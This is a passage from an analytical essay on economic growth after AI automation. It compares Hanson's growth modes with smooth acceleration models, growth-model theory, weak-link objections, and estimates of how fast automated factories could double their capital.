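Hanson's steps and the smooth curve agree more closely than their supporters' arguments suggest. In Hanson's preferred fit, output doubled 7.6 times during the farming era, and the doubling time then halved about 7.2 times. A smooth curve with B close to 1 would also produce nearly one halving per doubling. The two readings differ on timing, because Hanson puts the whole speedup at the end of an era, whereas Kremer and Roodman spread it out.

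For the gap between two transitions, this makes a big difference. Under Roodman's equation, the time left before output becomes infinite is:

time left = 1 / (B × growth rate)

An economy that doubles in a year has a continuously compounded growth rate of 69 percent. With B at 0.55, the model has output becoming infinite 2.6 years later. Growth is ten times faster when a tenth of that time remains, which is after 2.4 years. The table repeats this calculation for other cases and compares the results with Hanson's 8 to 16 doublings.

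| Reading of the past | Wait for at least tenfold faster growth, starting from yearly doubling | Starting from monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct modes | 8 to 16 years | 8 to 16 months |
| Smooth acceleration, B = 0.55 | 2.4 years | 10 weeks |
| Smooth acceleration, B = 1 | 1.3 years | 6 weeks |
| One-off industrial revolution | no prediction | no prediction |

Anyone who prefers a smooth curve to Hanson's steps should expect the second transition sooner, with no pause before it. If automation makes the economy double every year, the smooth curve gives a wait close to Hanson's "year or two", though for a different reason, but if the economy doubles every month, the wait is much shorter than a year. These figures assume that B would keep its historical value in an automated economy. Roodman estimated B from a period when people did the research, and it could easily be higher or lower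 once machines do it.

If the industrial revolution was a one-off caused by high wages and cheap coal in one country, its size and date don't help us predict what robots will do or when. Garfinkel remarked that someone who fully accepted two past jumps might reasonably put the odds of at least one more above even, but a second transition after AI automation would require two more. Philippon's model gives even less support for a second transition. In it, yearly gains stay equal while the total grows, so the growth rate falls towards zero until something changes the size of the gains.

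Cold Takes allows that growth may have accelerated in some periods and followed distinct modes in others. That may well be right, but it would make the gap harder to predict, because nobody would know which kind of period would follow automation.

### The forecasts against growth since 2000

Hanson and Roodman both fitted their models to data that ended in or around 2000, so the years since then are a fair test.

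On Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. It fell by about 3 percent in 2020. World Bank data in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* show output per person rising 12 percent from 2020 to 2024, while population grew by a little under 1 percent a year. The World Bank expected growth of 2.7 percent in 2025, the same as in the previous two years, according to Daily Sabah's *World Bank sees steady global growth, tougher slog for developing economies* (2025). Together, these figures put output in 2025 at about 2.3 times its 2000 level. The other rows of the table follow from the published formulas.

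| | Growth in world output, 2000 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Actual | about 2.3-fold |
| Hanson's plain sum of four modes | 3.1-fold |
| Hanson's preferred fit with three modes | 3.8-fold |
| Smooth curve reaching infinity in 2031 | about 16-fold |

All three forecasts are too high. In Hanson's preferred fit, industry, with a doubling time of 6.3 years, takes over in 2020, and total growth is close to 6 percent a year by 2025. Actual growth was less than half that. The comparison is a little unfair to Hanson because his data include DeLong's extra factor of four for new kinds of goods since 1800. Adding that factor at the same average pace would raise actual growth to about 2.7-fold, still well short of 3.8-fold.

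The smooth curve does much worse. Roodman's random shocks allow for slower paths than the one in the table, and his later fit, which includes the years to 2019, has adjusted to the slowdown. But it still overestimates growth. Its curve reaches infinity in 2047, which implies growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, while the average since 2000 was under 4 percent.

The plain sum of modes makes the closest forecast. It also did better in Hanson's own test on data up to 1900, although he likes this version less. This matters for the second transition because the plain sum splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps and allows a gap of three decades.

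Hanson's predicted dates have also moved later. His preferred fit gave dates for the next mode that included 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed before he published it. The plain sum gave 1963, 2032 and 2066, with 2162 as an outlier if our era lasts as long as that of animal brains. In 1998 Hanson thought the next transition might come within about fifty years. In 2000 he wrote of the next century, and by 2023 of the next few centuries. The date at which a smooth growth curve reaches infinity has also moved later, from 2004 in Hanson's attempt to 2047 in Roodman's.

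Slower growth today also lengthens the gap after automation. At 2.7 percent a year, output doubles every 26 years rather than every 15. With a speedup of about 120-fold, the middle of Hanson's range, the automated economy would double every 11 weeks. Eight to sixteen doublings would take from about 20 months to nearly three and a half years. That is not far from "a year or two", but the estimate depends on the starting growth rate.

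### Whether anyone may extend the trend

Hanson's formula describes growth without explaining it. Roodman points out that adding up steady modes implies that every mode already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but was too small to notice. Industry has doubled every fifteen years, so it would have had to double some 133,000 times since then, starting from far less than one atom's worth of output. Nobody believes this, including Hanson, who avoids the problem by suggesting that each mode needs an economy of some minimum size. But his equation doesn't include those minimum sizes, so we can't use the fit to estimate the size needed for the next mode.

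*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* uses the example of a bomb to question the value of historical trends. To judge whether a 100-megaton explosion over New York would wipe out humanity, we would consider the energy released and the area destroyed. We wouldn't object that past economic changes took decades and this one would take minutes. But we know that trend is irrelevant only because we have already thought about how bombs work. If we always have to understand the mechanism before we know whether a trend applies, it is hard to see what the trend adds.

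Hanson complained that his critic had no other way to estimate rates and was piling up several unlikely assumptions merely because they were possible. The critic answered that powerful planning programs are probably simple, so there is no reason to expect a long path to the first one. That argument offers a mechanism but no growth rate, and Hanson is right that a rough number from history is better than none. But the critic's point carries more weight for the second transition than for the first, because Hanson has no mechanism for the second comparable to the end of the labour shortage.

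J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology, accepts that there will be another jump, but in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* he calls weekly or monthly doubling "a bit hard to swallow". He argues that faster growth has to come from some feedback loop, not just a pattern in the numbers. As a guide to the next jump, he looks to computers and the internet, many of whose measures double in about a year. He guesses that computing previews the next economy, much as scientific publishing previewed the industrial one.

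Hall gets the same answer from a different series. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. If each speedup is about a quarter the size of the one before, the next would be 15-fold, and the economy would double every year. The jump after that would be only about fourfold, barely large enough to count as a second transition. The economy would then double every three months, and by Hanson's count of doublings this jump would come 8 to 16 years after the previous one.

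However, the fall from 250 to 60 is a single comparison, and Hall's series omits the change from animal brains to human hunters, which Hanson estimated at about 150-fold. Including it makes the factors 150, 250 and 60, which do not decline steadily.

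## What growth models say about acceleration after automation

Growth models describe the kind of feedback loop Hall asked for, in which output is invested in more of the things that produce it. In most of these models, replacing human labour makes growth jump to a higher rate and stay there. For a second jump, either machines must then reproduce faster, or research must expand quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

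### Why labour limits growth today

Extra machines add little without extra workers. In the standard textbook model, where capital earns about a third of all income, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26 percent if the workforce and technology stay the same. The extra machines wear out as fast as the old ones, so replacing worn-out machines eventually takes up all investment and growth stops.

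According to Trammell and Korinek's review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), rich countries have kept growing because better technology makes each worker about 2 percent more productive every year.

Hanson gave three reasons in IEEE Spectrum why replacing people with machines would speed up growth so much. Manufacturers could make machine workers far faster than families and schools can raise human ones, which might double or quadruple growth by itself. Workers made of computers would also keep getting cheaper, because the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown. And computers would improve faster as more of the economy used and studied them. The first effect raises growth only once, but the other two could keep raising it.

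### The AK model

Suppose machines do all the work, including the work of making machines. Twice as many machines can then produce twice as much, so

Y = A × K

where K is the capital stock, Y is output per year and A is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. The model takes its name from the right-hand side. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by sAK − dK a year. Dividing by K gives

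growth rate = sA − d

Since A is constant, output grows at the same rate as capital, and that rate doesn't change.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models a US economy that invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and has $2.50 of capital for every dollar of annual output. Each dollar of capital therefore produces $0.40 of output a year, of which $0.08 is reinvested. Subtracting the $0.05 lost to wear leaves growth of 3 percent a year, which is no faster than today. Automation would let capital grow without more workers, but growth would jump only if the automated economy also produced much more per unit of capital or reinvested much more.

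It might well do both. Much of today's capital is houses and roads, which don't make machines, and factories can already reproduce their own value in weeks or months. The table assumes that the economy reinvests half its output and shows how productive capital would have to be.

| Doubling time of the economy | Output per unit of capital per year | Time for capital to produce its own value |
|---|---|---|
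| 1 year | 1.5 | 8 months |
| 1 month | 17 | 3 weeks |
| 1 week | 72 | 5 days |
| 7 hours | about 1,660 | 5 hours |

Reinvesting half of output is plausible when returns are this high. In the standard model of saving, the share of output people reinvest depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. Under common assumptions, that share would be between half and nearly all.

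A higher saving rate can't cause the second transition, however, because an economy that already reinvests half its output could at most double its growth rate by reinvesting everything. Almost all of a tenfold or hundredfold speedup would have to come from an increase in A.

Hanson's 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models the first jump in more detail. It assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, so growth settles at a steady rate. Labour has a weight of 25 percent in production, ordinary computers 2 percent and other capital 50 percent. The human population grows 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Without machine intelligence, the economy grows 4.3 percent a year. With it, computers add labour's 25 percent weight to their own, and growth rises to 45 percent a year, doubling output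 every 18 months. If all the weights were a fifth larger, output would double in less than six months.

Keeping a few jobs exclusively human slowed growth surprisingly little. When those jobs had a weight of 5 percent, output doubled every 27 months instead of every 18. For growth to become another ten times faster, computer prices would have to halve about every two months, and nothing in the model would cause that. Hanson defended the 45 percent by pointing out that his extrapolation from history gave around 2025 as the median date for the economy to start doubling every one or two years, but the economy did not speed up then and has not since.

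Land also leads to a steady growth rate in Trammell and Korinek's review. Land and other natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If their share stayed at 5 percent and machines did everything else, output would grow 20 times as fast as technology improved, compared with about one and a half times as fast today. If technology improved 1 percent a year, output would grow 20 percent a year, and it would keep growing at that rate until technology began to improve faster.

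### Machines that reproduce faster

Hanson dismisses nanotechnology as a cause of the first transition because manufacturing is a small part of the economy, but this reasoning no longer holds once labour is cheap. Today a cheaper machine still needs an operator, and most income goes to wages. In an automated economy the operator is also a machine, so manufacturing includes making workers, and A is the rate at which machines make more machines. If a new technique raised that rate tenfold, growth would also rise about tenfold.

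But Hanson also gave a more general reason, which still holds. Improving one part of a system helps less and less while the other parts stay the same. Suppose machines take a month to reproduce, with two weeks spent making parts and two weeks on mining, power, transport and construction. Making the parts instantly would only halve the total time. A tenfold speedup requires cutting nine-tenths of the month, so nanotechnology could cause the second transition only if it also replaced most of the mines, power stations and building sites.

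Machines could also improve gradually. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second because A keeps rising. The growth rate then rises about as fast as A does. If A rises 2 percent a year, growth takes 115 years to become ten times faster. If A doubled every two years, as computing power per dollar has, it would take about seven years. For growth to become ten times faster within two years, A would have to double every seven months.

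These waits are the same whether the economy doubles every year or every month, which is a problem for Hanson's method. If technology improved by 2 percent a year regardless of the size of the economy, an economy that doubled every month would go through well over a thousand doublings before growth became ten times faster. It would reach physical limits long before that. Counting doublings makes sense only if technology improves faster when the economy grows faster.

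Cheaper AI workers would also make reproduction faster. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the hardware for one worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, and with a fifth of output reinvested, the economy would grow about 30 percent a year even without further technological progress. In their model, growing ten times faster would require the cost of an AI worker to fall by a factor of about 27, to roughly $560. If hardware prices halved every two years and better software halved the computing needed every year, that would take a little over three years.

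That is close to the gap Hanson suggests, but the calculation assumes that cheap AI workers can make up for scarce machinery. If every worker needed a fixed amount of equipment, growth would depend on how quickly factories could produce it, however cheap the workers became.

Consumption might also grow more slowly than the number of robots. In one case that Trammell and Korinek describe, machines can build more machines without people, but producing consumer goods and services still requires human labor. If capital has a weight of one-third in producing those goods and services, consumption doubles once for every three doublings of capital. Robots could then double every month while consumption doubled every three months, and a further speedup would raise both growth rates by the same proportion.

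### Research that speeds up with the economy

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes long-run acceleration to a feedback loop between population and ideas, much as Kremer did. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could restore it, because output can fund AI systems that do research without any need for population growth. Davidson concludes that this could plausibly lead to growth of more than 30 percent a year by 2100, but that it is far from certain.

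Erdil and Besiroglu turn the loop into two equations:

Y = A × Kᵝ

growth rate of A ∝ A⁻ᵠ × Iᵡ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A is now the level of technology, and I is the amount of research. β measures how much output rises when capital does. φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and χ measures how much additional research speeds up progress (Erdil and Besiroglu write λ for χ). If β is 1 and A is constant, this is the AK model again.

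Suppose research effort doubles and stays at the higher level. Progress speeds up at first, but it slows again as ideas get harder to find. By the time technology is improving at its old rate, its level is 2^(χ/φ) times what it would otherwise have been. If capital and research both double, output therefore rises in the end by a factor of 2^(β + χ/φ). When that factor is more than 2, each round of investment produces a proportionally larger one, and growth accelerates. The condition is

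β + χ/φ > 1

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated χ/φ at about 0.32 for the US economy. Growth would therefore accelerate in a fully automated economy if β were above 0.68. If β were 1, as in the AK model, growth would accelerate for any positive χ/φ.

The equations also give a rough idea of how long a second transition would take. Jones and Tonetti use values equivalent to a χ of 1 and a φ of 3. With those values, a β of 1 and negligible depreciation, output has to double about four times for the growth rate to double once. Capital doubles three times in the process, which is the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of one to five doublings of robots. For growth to become ten times faster, output has to double about 13 times, which is within Hanson's range of 8 to 16.

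This agreement is partly luck, since Hanson expects a speedup of at least 60-fold, which would take about 24 doublings under these equations. Still, the agreement gives some support for counting doublings.

The table compares how long it takes for growth to become ten times faster. In the last row, technology is already improving at a quarter of output's growth rate when the wait begins, the ratio at which the equations settle.

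| How technology improves | Starting from yearly doubling | Starting from monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year, regardless of the economy | 115 years | 115 years |
| Doubling every two years, regardless of the economy | 7 years | 7 years |
| With automated research, starting at 1 percent a year | about 8 years | about a year |
| With automated research already up to speed | about 5 years | about 5 months |

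On these numbers, a second transition within a year or two is believable if the first leads the economy to double every month or few months, but it would take longer if automation only brings yearly doubling.

Hanson's 1998 paper includes a variant in which growth can keep accelerating without reaching a plateau. Technology improves with production experience (learning by doing), at a strength Hanson chose to match growth at the time. If labour's weight then falls from 25 to 24.1 percent as machines take over, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 24 percent, growth accelerates indefinitely. In this variant, acceleration would start long before machines did nearly all the work. But because a one-point fall in labour's weight turns ordinary growth into endless acceleration, the model is too sensitive to predict when anything would happen. Hanson assumed steady technological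 progress for his main results to keep them conservative.

### Feedback between software, chips and production

The figure of 0.32 is an average for the whole economy, and how much research achieves differs a lot between fields. Trammell and Korinek note that the efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve it. If chip research didn't benefit much from progress elsewhere, χ/φ for chips is about 5. The computing needed for a given AI capability has halved about every year, which means that software efficiency has doubled about every year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, so χ/φ for software is above 1.

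These differences matter most before robots do physical work. If research is automated but production still needs people, growth accelerates without limit only if χ/φ is above 1. If the ratio is one-third, automated research would raise the long-run growth rate by only half. At the values for software and chips, research could accelerate by itself. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, which extends the condition for acceleration to an economy where software and hardware both increase the number of AI researchers.

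An early takeoff in research would shorten the gap between the two transitions. Trammell and Korinek estimate that with software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months. If research effort grew that fast, and AI researchers could divide up the work without getting in one another's way, the values in Jones and Tonetti's model imply that technology would eventually improve by about 28 percent a year. The robot economy would then start much nearer to the last row of the table than to the row above it.

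AI researchers might still run short of information to learn from. Trammell and Korinek suggest that useful research may depend on information from real production, which grows only as fast as the economy does. Hanson similarly wrote in 2008 that most small improvements come from builders and users, not research labs. If they are right, even millions of AI researchers couldn't get far ahead of production, but research would speed up once production did. This favours measuring the gap between the two transitions in doublings of the economy.

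But if some experiments have to be done one after another, technological progress may have a maximum rate, however many researchers there are. Growth would still accelerate after full automation, but slowly. If the maximum rate of technological progress were 10 percent a year, growth would take 23 years to become ten times faster.

Companies also need a reason to pay for research. An inventor profits only until someone else invents something better, so if inventions came ever faster, each might earn too little to cover its cost. In some growth models, this keeps growth from exploding even when machines do all the research. But a month in an economy that doubles monthly is worth about as much to an inventor as fifteen years is today, because the market doubles in either period. So this limit on the pace of invention probably rises as the economy speeds up, and it would mainly stop technology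 from getting far ahead of economic growth.

### Weak links

Charles Jones raises a different objection in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. If production needs many different tasks, the slowest ones hold back the rest. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate.

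Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up some share of GDP:

output multiplies by (1 / (1 − share))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, no substitution is possible, and at one, the gain from an infinite amount of one task would be infinite. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinite software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by a little less than a fifth.

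Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, attributes the 19 percent gain in Jones's article to automating half of all economic inputs. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives 19 percent for automating a third of GDP and 35 percent for half, so the editor may have mistaken half of labour for half of all inputs.

These gains are small partly because the calculation keeps the amount of every other task fixed. But Binder points out that workers could move to the tasks that still needed people. Suppose people start by doing equal amounts of every task, and machines then take over 95 percent of the tasks with infinite productivity. The formula gives a 3.6-fold gain. If all the workers move to the remaining 5 percent, the gain is 20 times larger, or about 72-fold.

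A 72-fold increase is about six doublings, fewer than the eight at the low end of Hanson's range. It could easily produce a few years of very fast growth, but growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. A small set of tasks that always requires people could therefore allow something like the first transition but prevent the second.

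How soon machines might take over the last tasks depends on how fast they improve. Jones and Tonetti simulate two possibilities:

- Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have in US private business since 1950. Income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its current trend.
- Machines everywhere improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Growth is nearly 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

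In the faster simulation, human weak links delay the first transition by decades compared with what many AI researchers expect, but once those links are gone, the second follows with almost no gap. Jones and Tonetti approximate the simulation with a single accelerating curve, like Roodman's but steeper. On that curve, growth becomes ten times faster about 15 months after output first doubles within a year.

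The numbers are uncertain and have changed between versions of the work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a forecast that output will be only 4 percent higher by 2040, with an explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports 13 percent growth in 2040 in the fastest case, but expects at least 30 percent because he or she thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

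The assumed pace of automation is a weak point. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines over people in private business could be as little as 0.1 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Future automation could also outpace that of the computer industry, where for most of its history people had to work out how to automate each task separately. AI that could learn new tasks by itself might take over the remaining work much faster.

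For the second transition, the bigger gap in the model is that it assumes machines improve at the same rate at every task, so no weak links remain once people no longer do any of the work. But a real automated economy might still have to wait for concrete to set or crystals to grow, and these steps could become the new weak links. The delays would matter little if the economy doubled every year, but if it doubled every day, a single step that took a month could hold up everything.

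### Whether the result depends on an exact number

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond objects that the AK model works only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If it is even slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth fades. If it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity.

He is right about the very long run, but the second transition would take only perhaps 8 to 16 doublings of capital. With an exponent of 0.95, which would fit an economy where land and other resources earn 5 percent of income, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 3 percent. After 16 doublings, the economy still grows more than half as fast as it did at the start. With an exponent of two-thirds, growth falls to about a sixth of its starting rate after just eight doublings. So the exponent has to be close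 to 1, but it doesn't have to equal 1.

An exponent slightly below 1 would thus leave the first transition largely intact but matter more for the second, because growth would slow unless better technology made up the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that research would make up the difference as long as β is above 0.68. Hammond doubts this too. He expects the return to research to fall towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough, because extra AI workers would eventually have little left to add. If β were 0.95, the return would have to fall from 0.32 to below 0.05 before growth stopped accelerating. That is a large fall, but nobody has measured the return in an economy where machines do the research.

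Hammond himself expects AI to bring a temporary speedup made up of many separate waves of adoption, and he struggles to imagine growth of 30 percent a year lasting long. One reason is that people are the final consumers and have only 24 hours in a day. If owners of capital kept spending all their income on more capital, production would exceed what people wanted to buy.

This objection seems stronger for the second transition than for the first, because after eight doublings output would be 256 times larger while the human population would hardly have changed. In the models Trammell and Korinek review, growing wealth doesn't normally reduce saving enough to stop acceleration, except when people become less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer. People who already had everything they wanted might behave like that. Growth could still continue if governments, companies or the machines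 themselves had reasons to expand.

### How fast an economy can absorb a new technology

Hanson himself argued against rapid change in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), the essay that Finney found hard to reconcile with the later forecasts. He argued that a new technology speeds up overall growth only if it improves the worst investment that anyone still finds worth making. If it only improves some good investments, companies use up the extra profit racing to be first. Most technologies are too narrow to pass this test. Even nearly free electricity generation would have only a small effect at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery.

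AI that replaced labour would be broad enough to cause the first transition, because almost every investment uses labour. A technology that caused the second would have to be just as broad, improving nearly every kind of capital in an economy that by then consisted almost entirely of capital.

In another respect, the essay makes the second transition look easier than the first. Hanson distinguishes a slow mode of growth, where people's impatience limits investment, from a fast mode, where only the world's wealth limits it. In the slow mode, better technology mainly leads people to save more and hardly changes the return on investment. In the fast mode, it raises returns, and growth can rise with them. Hanson thought historical trends would take the world economy into the fast mode around 2150. Full automation would get it there sooner, and the next broad technology would then affect growth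 much more directly than computers or electricity did.

Old equipment would also be less of an obstacle. At present rates of investment and growth, about half of all capital is more than eight years old, so a better kind of machine takes a long time to spread. In an economy that doubles every month, at least half of all capital is less than a month old. If factories switched to a better design, the new machines would outnumber the old ones within about a month, even if nobody scrapped anything, or within days if the new machines also reproduced ten times faster.

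## How fast automated factories could reproduce themselves

Whether a second transition could come within Hanson's year or two depends heavily on whether the automated economy doubles every month or every year. We can't predict the speed from growth models, because they take the productivity of machines as given. Factory accounts, robot prices and the energy needed to make materials suggest that automated factories would double about once a year at first, or every four to eight months after a redesign. Doubling in weeks would require new technology.

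### AI directing human workers

In their Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to rise tenfold before robots take over manual work. Manual workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could advise each of them, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar reach the tenfold figure by multiplying three rough factors. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, the best firms are about three times as productive as the average, and people leaving office jobs might double the manual workforce.

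The last factor looks too high for the world as a whole, where manual workers far outnumber office workers, as one commenter pointed out. According to the authors' summary for Forethought, the gain would come within a few years. The gain would give robot makers a larger industrial base to start from, but it wouldn't change how fast robots could reproduce after that.

### Two estimates of about a year

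Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate the initial doubling time of robots. Both assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

One estimate compares factories' annual output with the value of their capital. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, manufacturing takes a little over two years to produce the value of its own capital. (The note gives the dollar figures in billions, but they must be trillions, since Binder's *AI Industrial Takeoff* (2026) puts all private plant and equipment in the US at about $27 trillion.)

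Davidson and Hadshar adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which slows growth slightly. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, and robots would not be free, but Davidson and Hadshar expect round-the-clock operation to more than make up for that. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

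They leave out compounding, which would shorten the doubling time. If new capital goes to work immediately, capital that produces 48 percent of its own value each year doubles in 17 months, ignoring wear.

The other estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost about $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months.

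Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short, for two reasons:

- Today's robot price covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots had to double within a year, the factory would have to pay for itself within a year too, and its contribution to the price would rise tenfold.
- A five-month doubling would require builders to finish new factories in weeks instead of a year or two, which would be very expensive and might not be possible with current technology.

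They judge that these penalties mostly disappear if robots double every two years, so they raise the estimate to one or two years. AI could also replace the human thinking that goes into making a robot. If that thinking makes up half the cost of a robot, the doubling time falls to about a year or less.

The tenfold penalty applies only to the factory's share of the price. By their figures, before any saving from AI, a robot pays for itself in about 13 months if the factory accounts for a fifth of the price, 19 months if it accounts for half, and two years if it accounts for all of it. The estimate is therefore fairly robust, even though nobody knows the share.

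Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the factory comparison. Their headline is also more definite than their appendix, which ends by putting the first doublings at "a few years, rather than months or decades".

### Following the whole supply chain

Manufacturers depend on mines, power stations and railways, which need capital of their own. Binder includes all of that capital in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the series of posts behind his estimate of yearly doubling. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

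Suppose the economy reinvests everything it makes. For each product, with g as the growth rate,

output = amount used up as inputs + replacement of worn-out capital + g × capital in use

Take an economy with a single product. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of replacements, and requires 75 cents of capital. That leaves 45 cents for expansion, so the growth rate g is 0.45 / 0.75, or 60 percent a year. With continuous compounding, the economy doubles in 14 months.

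Binder solves the same equation for 398 industries at once and finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds an assumption to the rows above it.

| Assumption | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
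| Robots and computing cost what Binder expects | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment takes 1 month to enter service, buildings 6 | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume as much as a standard saving model predicts | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, doubling every 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything. He finds similar rates in a less detailed model of 18 rich countries, so the result isn't peculiar to US industry.

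Robots are a small part of what an automated economy must build to reproduce itself. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour at $30 an hour around the clock, it pays for itself in six weeks. The economy still needs about a year to double, because it also has to build everything else. In the mix of output that grows fastest, robots make up only 1.4 percent. Construction makes up about 20 percent, compared with 5 percent today, and machinery 17 percent, compared with 1 percent.

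In Binder's detailed figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25 if plants are run as they are today. In his article for a general audience, he nonetheless writes that even such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

In Binder's simulation of the slow start, in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery and metals double in months while utilities grow most slowly. The model has only 71 industries, so it could miss a shortage of something specific.

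A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff* suspects that advanced computer chips are such a case, because chipmaking is very complex and slow to expand. The shortage might appear only after about the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chip production accounts for a small share of the capital, and that the economy can make up for long lead times by building more capacity in advance. But he agreed that his tables might hide the problem by counting chipmaking as part of a larger industry.

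A more basic criticism is that Binder assumes full automation and then works out what is physically possible. Vasco Grilo made this point when he shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. He thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion could happen but gives very little evidence about whether it will. This is less of a problem for the gap between the two transitions, because the gap only begins once machines do nearly all the work.

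### Why Hanson's factories are faster

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson says factories could double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but he gives no source. Binder's figures suggest that Hanson could be right about individual factories but too optimistic about the economy.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long each industry would need to make enough of its own product to double its capacity, including whatever its suppliers would need of that product. The results are close to Hanson's:

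| Industry | Time to reproduce its own product |
|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 18 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days |
| Electric power | 30 days |
| Oil and gas | 41 days |

Yet the whole economy takes about seven months to double in the same calculation. A new machine-tool factory needs steel, buildings, trucks and power lines as well as machine tools, and the existing factories have to supply tools to all the industries that make those things. If ten industries could each reproduce their own product in three weeks, but each also had to supply as much to each of the other nine, together they would need thirty weeks.

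Hanson's *The Age of Em* measures factory reproduction by how long a factory takes to produce its own mass, which overstates how fast factories could reproduce. An assembly plant can ship its own weight in cars fairly quickly because most of that weight arrives as steel and finished parts, so the plant doesn't have to mine the ore or build the steelworks.

### Factories that nobody works in

Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling assumes factories designed for human workers at human wages. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he works out what would happen if engineers redesigned production for robots using only methods that industry uses or has used.

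The change Binder is most confident about is to stop building things that only people need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems. If construction is as fast as the best current examples, this change alone brings the doubling time to between nine and ten months. AI could also run every plant more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of this gap.

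If the economy doubled every year, it would also make more sense to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Over 30 years, such an economy would grow about a billionfold, so a machine that lasted that long would be a negligible part of the economy for almost all of its working life.

The last change is to use more labour. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of the current wage. A steel mill from 1947 that employed fifty people might then be a better investment than a modern mill with five employees and far more machinery. When Binder's model can use production methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017, it mostly uses the oldest ones for heavy industrial goods.

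Combining these changes gives a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder doesn't think factories using existing or past methods could double much faster. At that rate, 8 to 16 doublings would take about three to eleven years, so a second transition within a year or two would require the economy to adopt better technology early.

### Waiting for construction

As growth speeds up, waiting becomes a bigger obstacle. Binder illustrates this with an economy whose capital would grow at a rate r if new machines started work immediately. If they have to wait for a time L, the actual growth rate g satisfies

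g = r × e^(−gL)

Long construction times don't set a minimum doubling time. If mines take three years to build, an economy that doubles every year can still have enough of them by starting work now on the mines it will need when it is eight times larger. But more of its capital is then always in unfinished projects.

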